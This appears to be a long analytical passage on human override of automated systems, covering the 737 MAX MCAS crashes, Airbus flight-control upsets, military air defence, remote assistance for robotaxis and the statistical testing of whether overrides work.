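The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. It acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later, so an override with these switches was only temporary.

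On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly fitted sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee, a third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the two cut-out switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

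The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, which still had the fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots reversed each push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

An Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault on 10 March 2019, and they did use the switches:

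1. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall.
2. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this.
3. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS acted again. He reversed that movement fully, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first.
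4. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled their own electric trim.
5. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and could not correct the trim with the manual wheel.
6. About 32 seconds before the impact, the electric trim briefly responded to the pilots, so someone had presumably turned it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

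All 157 people aboard died.

The manual trim wheel should have been the last safeguard. The Air Current's *Vestigial design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* explains why it hardly moved. When pilots pull back on the control column, the elevator at the rear of the stabiliser deflects, and the air pushing on it loads the screw that the trim wheel turns. The load grows with speed. To free the wheel, the crew would have had to stop pulling and let the nose drop, which is terrifying near the ground.

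Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* cites investigators' figures showing that, at the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, turning the trim wheel took 42 to 53 pounds of force and correcting the trim would have taken 40 turns. In simulator trials, the wheel would not move at all above 220 knots with the stabiliser that far out of trim.

The crew had left the engines at take-off thrust, which helps explain the speed. The French accident investigator, BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first acted. That request was reasonable, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim, but slowing down would not have solved the problem. In test results from the interim report, copied in the pilots' forum post *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, the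 trim wheel was "barely movable" even at 220 knots, and pilots could not complete one turn.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with normal control movements, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow the procedure they had memorised, all without exceptional skill or strength. American certification guidance allowed such assumptions.

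Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not experience the shaking column or the alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes that the accident crews faced. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

Boeing expected pilots to respond in about four seconds, but it had some evidence that this was too optimistic. CBS News reports that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem. He considered the condition "catastrophic". An airline crew with no warning could easily take longer.

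After the first crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered that pilots be given a description of the symptoms and told to leave the switches in the cut-out position. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would react successfully within ten seconds. The FAA treated a quick reaction as the whole task, but the Ethiopian crew's hardest problem came after they had used the switches.

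Shepardson reported that after Boeing's redesign, MCAS could no longer operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, which would have blocked it on all three flights. It could also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved, so the pilots could override it.

### When a protection acts on false data

On an Airbus, the computers may act on false data even after the pilots have taken over. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and for two minutes the crew dealt with mostly spurious warnings. Then the flight computers pitched the nose down. AVweb's *Qantas Dive Traced To Computer Glitch* notes that these computers still command the control surfaces when the autopilot is off.

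The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the error to a check meant to filter out bad readings. The computers normally compared two angle-of-attack values with a third, then averaged the two. If one of the two jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through.

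The command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, and a second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew responded well and landed 50 minutes after the first drop, but could not have prevented it.

Hard limits are still defensible despite this case. The ATSB found no other known case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft types. If the protections prevented even a few stalls in that time, they have probably saved more people than they have hurt. Airbus kept the protections and redesigned the check.

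A JetBlue A320 had a milder upset on 30 October 2025. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of American accident records, says the aircraft lost about 100 feet at 35,000 feet in smooth air, and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds, according to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. Machines therefore both caused and corrected the upset before a pilot could have done much.

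People intervened later and on a far larger scale after Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Regulators in Europe and the United States issued emergency orders on 28 November, and airlines had until 30 November to comply. In the worst case, the elevators could move violently enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength, according to EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026).

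ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that, for many aircraft, the fix essentially reversed a recent software update and took at most a few hours. Older aircraft needed new hardware. Knight Capital had also gone back to an earlier version of its software, which spread the fault to seven more servers. Airbus had time to identify the faulty version before telling anyone to change it.

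### Control returned without explanation

The computers on an Airbus can also hand back control when they lose data they need. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

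The pilots had full authority over the aircraft but did not understand what it was doing. According to the NTSB, the French investigators found that the cockpit display messages did not help the crew quickly diagnose the blocked probes or connect them with the right procedure. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and it could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

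Kahn and colleagues report a concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on them. A pilot who has spent years in an aircraft that prevents stalls has had little reason to fear pulling back on the stick. The protection should not switch off without a clear explanation. The NTSB has since recommended that cockpit systems show pilots which action matters most when several alerts occur at once.

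### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the best evidence for letting a machine take over from a person. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Just before recovery becomes impossible, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

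The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. One was a student who passed out during a training flight in 2016 as his jet went into a steep dive. These saves are more convincing than most safety statistics, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would very likely crash without the system.

A conscious pilot can override the system's automatic recovery, for instance if the map is wrong. The designers also ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits so long to act that a pilot who meant to recover would already have done so. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and would switch off a system that kept pulling them up.

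MCAS had much the same authority to move the nose but acted on much weaker evidence. It relied on one sensor, could intervene when the aircraft was in no danger, and activated again after the pilots had countered it.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy chose opposite defaults for very similar machines. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use them.

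The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied on drills more than judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two involved misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and operators confirmed the wrong target. They could have refused, but they had been trained to act quickly and trust the machine.

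The Navy trains Aegis crews to doubt their equipment. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when the system could do it alone. Yet in July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

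These cases can't show which service has the safer policy, because nobody has counted the attacks that each would have handled correctly. But they suggest that no single default suits every target. A ballistic missile is fast and hard to mistake for an airliner, so automatic fire is easier to defend. An aircraft usually leaves more time and may be full of passengers, so a person should have to check the identification against a source other than the display that shows it.

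### The limits of manual override

Sometimes people have too little time to override a machine. The Qantas pilots would have had to recognise and cancel a command that lasted less than two seconds. Seat belts could still help, but at least 60 passengers were seated with theirs unfastened, and the ATSB found that people who were not strapped in were hurt more often and more badly. Where people can't intervene in time, designers have to prevent the fault or limit the harm it does.

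An override may also take too much strength. The force needed to turn the Ethiopian aircraft's trim wheel was 190 to 240 newtons, about four times what the UN allows at a car's steering wheel, and the crew would have had to sustain it for 40 turns. The force rises with speed and with the size of the error, so a wheel that turns easily in a routine check may be useless in an emergency. Engineers need to measure the force in the worst conditions in which a crew might have to turn the wheel.

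People can have an effective override without knowing it. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This disabled MCAS, which could not act with the flaps out. But the crew had no indication of why the trouble had stopped, and it came back when they raised the flaps again.

Some overrides remove help that the person still needs. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, leaving them only the manual trim wheel. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands. A crew with that switch could have stopped MCAS and still used the electric motor to reverse its trim changes.

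Finally, the person may be wrong, in which case giving them more authority makes things worse. A second opinion sometimes helps. The third pilot on the first Lion Air flight wasn't handling the controls, which may be why he saw what the other two had missed. But it helps less when everyone expects the same thing. Several trained people on the Vincennes were identifying aircraft, and intelligence warnings had led them to expect an attack that weekend.

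## Intervening from a distance in driverless cars

The third pilot on the Lion Air flight could see the cockpit, but many driverless cars carry nobody who could offer a second opinion. Help has to come from an operations centre, which may be on another continent. The operator there sees only what the car's cameras send and may have been dealing with a different car a few seconds earlier.

### What happens when the car is unsure

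In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck should pull off the freeway by itself if nobody answers. This is remote assistance, in which a person sends information or advice and the vehicle keeps control of its own motion. Waymo's reply sets out how an exchange goes:

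1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle across its lane, and sends a request. It goes on making its own driving decisions in the meantime, which may mean waiting where it is.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path around the obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
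5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from another car.

Waymo says the average exchange lasts "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves the vast majority of its queries before an agent answers. Its agents do not watch the cars continuously. This spares them the monitoring that Bainbridge thought nobody could sustain, but the car has to decide when it needs help.

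Motional's cars typically stop, then send a remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote exchanges concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

Remote staff can also help after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had hurried into the road between stopped vehicles. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent could hardly have prevented the collision, and Waymo does not design its requests to remote agents for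 that purpose.

### Driving from another room

Tesla goes further and allows remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls the steering and speed directly. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its operators may do this only after every other option has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says an operator can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it, which would be a good reason to allow remote driving if the car were stuck on a railway crossing.

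Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in a fast lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Nobody had used this tool outside training when Waymo wrote to Markey in February.

Delay is the main technical problem with remote driving. The operator sees the road as it was when the video left the car, and the operator's command takes more time to travel back. At 10 mph a car covers 4.5 metres a second, so a total delay of half a second costs 2.2 metres. The table adds one second for the operator to react and assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared:

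| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled during the reaction | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 8.1 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 13.4 m | 12.8 m | 33 m |

Tesla's limit therefore keeps the stopping distance under two car lengths, while at ordinary city speeds the operator would need 33 metres of clear road to stop. An operator watching delayed video also tends to turn for too long and then overcorrect, much as the second mate did on the cruise ship.

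A half-second delay is a pessimistic but plausible figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Motional's video takes about 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and the agent's replies take another 80. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Neither company allows remote driving. Tesla allows it but did not give a figure for its delay.

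Markey's staff also criticise Waymo because signals take a median of 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's agents in the Philippines, compared with 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States. This matters much less, because an extra tenth of a second is trivial in an exchange that lasts several seconds. The time an agent spends studying the picture does more to make the answer out of date.

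Tesla has reported at least three crashes that involved remote intervention. In the latest, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston, and the remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The others happened in July 2025 and January 2026. At 2 mph, a car travels less than half a metre during a half-second delay, so the Houston operator may simply not have seen the stump. It is also hard to judge the risk from three crashes unless Tesla discloses how often its operators drive.

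### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked how often remote staff step in, and all seven companies refused to tell him. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to grow. May Mobility said that companies count these sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro warned of security and privacy risks. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and did not answer the questions about delay and about crashes in which remote assistance played a part.

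Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has a less flattering explanation. Futurism quotes her as saying the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are."

Waymo has a fair point that a raw count of requests would exaggerate how much its cars depend on people, since the cars settle most of the questions themselves. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would correct for the exaggeration, and Waymo withheld it too. One annual figure per company would reveal very little to competitors, and a regulator could collect the details in confidence. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill that would set reporting requirements, along with standards for delay, location and qualifications. No federal standard covered any of these when the report appeared in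 March.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By late November, the school district in Austin, where buses carry enforcement cameras, had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. During one, a student was still in the road, according to a district letter reported by Michigan Public (2025).

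Waymo traced the problem to software it had deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars are programmed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. It then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on to clear the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations linked to this fault and no collisions. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

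The violations continued, and by late January 2026 Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At least one later violation had a different cause, which the NTSB describes in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went by. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The driver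 behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had behaved better than the people around it until a human agent advised it. If the agent had said nothing, the car would probably have stayed where it was. An override normally protects people from a machine that takes too many risks, but this car was suitably cautious until the agent's advice removed that caution.

All the companies told Markey that their cars reject unsafe advice, but this main safeguard did not help here, and he cites the incident in his report as a reason to doubt their assurance. The safeguard probably works for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. On East Oltorf Street, however, the road ahead may well have been clear, and the danger was what a child might do next. The car had requested help because its software could not confidently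 interpret the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer about them.

Markey's report also raises the question of whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither is a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to be licensed. The bus's arms were out throughout, so even old pictures would have shown them. The NTSB has not explained the agent's wrong answer. Perhaps the picture was poor, or the agent saw other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was not loading.

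Waymo could make such mistakes less dangerous by having two agents check any vehicle that may be a school bus, and letting the car pass only if both say it isn't one. Mistaking another vehicle for a school bus only makes the car wait briefly, but missing a real one can put a child at risk. If each agent misread one school bus in 100 and their errors were independent, both would misread about one in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller because both would see the same picture, and the extra answers would take up more of the agents' time.

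The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo pointed to the 10,000 or more violations a year that human drivers in Austin used to commit. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's violation rate is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Violation counts can't settle the disagreement without counts of how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter.

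Koopman is more convincing on what should happen in the meantime. A human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system that would force a company to suspend operations or keep its cars out of situations they handle badly. A pause of a few hours on school days, like California's freeway ban, seems reasonable, especially after a first fix has failed.

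On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although that period included the summer holidays. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its final report would be due in early 2027.

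### How many agents a fleet needs

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). That is about 43 cars each. Whether it is enough depends on how often the cars ask and how long an answer takes, which Waymo does not publish. Suppose that all the cars are in service, each asks once every two hours, and each request occupies an agent for one minute. The number of busy agents is then

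$$3{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{60} = 25$$

so the company has 45 to spare. If something makes every car ask five times as often, it needs 125 agents. The 70 on duty can answer 4,200 requests an hour, but 7,500 are coming in, and the queue starts to grow by 3,300 an hour.

The queue would not grow at that rate for long, because a stopped car sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving send requests only as fast as the agents can answer them. At 2.5 requests an hour per moving car, that happens with 1,680 cars driving and the other 1,320 stopped, each waiting about 19 minutes. Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so it is usually cheaper to reduce the number of requests the cars send.

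A real surge is also likely to be local. If 1,000 of the cars were in one city and the other 2,000 kept sending requests for help at the normal rate, the agents would fall behind once each car in that city sent more than about three an hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage shut off traffic lights and disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The article puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars.

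Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the blackout. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm before it went ahead, a precaution left over from the company's early operations. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo product director told city supervisors the cars coped well at first. As the blackout continued into the evening, more cars sent requests, and the people answering them fell behind.

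City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stalled more than once. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, and video showed fire engines and buses stuck behind other stalled cars. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

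Waymo suspended its service that evening and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller outages, and the company had not planned for hundreds of cars following it at once.

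Waymo has since been giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where pedestrians and other drivers are improvising. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the agents stopped a car from making a mistake, another figure Waymo has not published.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

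More than three months later, a larger group of passengers was stranded in Wuhan, China, when at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis from the technology company Baidu stopped in the roads on 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

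Police blamed a "system failure", and The Express Tribune (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. More agents might not have helped, because a fault that disables a whole fleet leaves them with no working cars to advise. In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars were waiting for people to answer. Stopping is a tolerable safe state for one robotaxi on a quiet street, but a hundred stopped on busy and elevated roads can trap their passengers and block the vehicles coming to help.

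China responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, and that the pause also stopped Baidu's competitors from expanding. That is harsh on companies whose cars had kept running, but any fleet that relies on a central service could fail similarly.

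### What police and firefighters can do

A police officer can wave a human driver out of the way, but usually has to reach the company to get a stalled driverless car moved. Waymo runs a telephone line for this and says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times during the blackout, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The line failed when the city needed it because the surge that stalled the cars also delayed the people answering the telephone. A separate team for emergency calls would avoid this delay.

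When a driverless car can't be moved remotely, somebody at the scene has to move it. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, an officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, and there have been at least six similar cases. San Francisco and Waymo agree that companies rely too much on emergency workers for this, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Moving the cars by hand could get harder as designs change. Waymo's current cars have a steering wheel, but Tesla's Cybercab doesn't, so an officer who finds one blocking a fire station's driveway will need Tesla's remote operators or a tow truck.

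In July 2026, the head of NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to stop their cars from driving into emergency scenes and obstructing emergency vehicles. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and in effect from 1 July 2026, requires companies to maintain an emergency line and to fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link, so that an officer standing beside it can talk to a person. Police, who previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

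The same law lets emergency officials send the company an electronic message marking out an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. For a house fire, this is much better than telephoning about one car at a time, because it keeps more cars from arriving. It is less effective for cars already there. Even if the company sends the instruction on time, a car that has lost its mobile connection won't receive it, and one boxed in by other stalled cars can't leave.

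## Testing whether an override works and who answers when it fails

California gives robotaxi companies two minutes to redirect their fleets, but a company can't know whether it could do that in a blackout until it tries. The same is true of brake pedals and stop buttons. Pressing a stop button on a quiet morning shows that the wiring works, but a technician also has to test whether a bored operator would notice a fault and press the button in time.

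### A test procedure

For a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises, a test could go as follows:

1. List the departures that matter. Complaints, near-crashes and the manufacturer's safety case are good places to look. Rank them by how much harm they could do and how little time they leave. Include rules that somebody may have set wrongly, since these trigger no alarm.
2. Inject each departure without notice. On a test track, engineers might let the car drive well for 40 minutes and then make it drift towards a foam barrier, with a second set of controls as a backup. Airports do something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.
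3. Time detection, decision, action and machine response separately. An eye tracker shows when the driver looked at the barrier, sensors show when the hands moved, and the car's data show when its path changed.
4. Count wrong interventions as well as missed ones. In some runs, the car should approach a hazard that it is about to handle correctly.
5. Repeat the test with people who are tired, busy or new to the system.
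6. Repeat it after every software change. An update that makes the steering smoother may also remove the small jerk that used to alert the driver.

Timing each stage separately shows designers what to fix. Suppose drivers have three seconds but need four: 2.2 to look at the hazard, 0.8 to decide, 0.6 to act, and 0.4 for the car to respond. Halving the car's response time would save only 0.2 seconds, so the designers should work on the warning. However, a driver can look straight at a hazard without recognising it, so some of the recorded decision time is really detection time.

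The test should also include more than one kind of failure. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. A driver who copes well when the car drifts without an alert may still obey a false message to change lanes.

Testing oversight by experiment is expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare it with a checklist, on which an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. A checklist is cheaper, but a company can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist usually gives a clear result, because the button either exists or doesn't,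 so the potential harm from a failure would be a better reason to run an experiment.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose 300 drivers each face one surprise failure and all of them intervene in time. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an override works in all of 300 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure rule out rates above about $3/n$ at that confidence level.

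| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out 1% from 299 to about 470.

A failure rate of 1% may be fine for a warehouse truck that bumps into shelves, but far too high for a rare, severe event in a large fleet. If a million cars each need a rescue once a year, 1% means 10,000 failed rescues a year. Keeping that number below ten requires a failure rate under 0.001%. A tester who surprises each volunteer only once would need about 300,000 volunteers to demonstrate that rate.

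Nobody will run that test, so designers have to rely less on the person, by making the dangerous event rarer or adding an automatic backup. If the driver and the backup each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. Confirming the two 1% rates separately takes about 600 trials, whereas confirming the combined rate directly takes about 30,000. But the separate tests can't establish the combined rate if the failures are linked, as when fog blinds a camera and a driver at the same time.

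The trials also have to be independent of each other. Testing 30 people ten times each is cheaper than testing 300 people once, but someone who is slow once will probably be slow again. If the correlation between one person's results is $\rho$ and each person does $m$ trials, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, so observing no failures rules out only failure rates above 3.7%. Even this bound is optimistic, because volunteers expect another surprise after the first.

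### Controllability ratings

Carmakers have a formal way to claim that a driver can handle a fault. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, asks engineers to rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3. Exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C1 to C3:

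| Rating | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The sum of the three digits determines how rigorous the design has to be. A total of 10 requires level D, the strictest, while 9 requires C, 8 requires B, and 7 requires A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality control. Sharp, unwanted steering at motorway speed might score S3 and E4. With C3 the total is 10, so the steering system has to meet level D. If the manufacturer argues for C1, the total drops to 8 and level B is enough, which allows cheaper hardware and less checking. The manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to assume that drivers can easily control the car when the steering fails.

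An honest claim that drivers can cope rests on tests with ordinary drivers who don't know what is coming. The standard accepts 20 out of 20 drivers coping as reasonable support for C2. By the formula above, that result shows only that at least 86% of drivers can cope, a little short of the 90% C2 requires. Supporting C1 would take 299 drivers, all of whom cope, so a C1 rating usually rests on engineering judgement.

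The standard also assumes a driver who is rested, trained and obeying the law. That is reasonable for a fault in a car driven by hand. In a Level 2 car the reasoning can become circular, because the manufacturer relies on an attentive driver to make the system safe while the system makes the driver less attentive. Testing a fault without the alarms that would come with it, as Boeing did with MCAS, can also inflate a rating.

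ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers software that works as designed but misreads the road. For Level 2 cars, UNECE defines controllability as the probability of avoiding harm, whether the driver, the system or something outside the car created the hazard. Approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests, and monitoring of cars in use.

### Why counts of real interventions mislead

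When cars are monitored in use, the number of interventions depends on the supervisors as well as the machine. This is true even for a fleet that produces thousands of interventions, which seems to avoid the problem of small samples.

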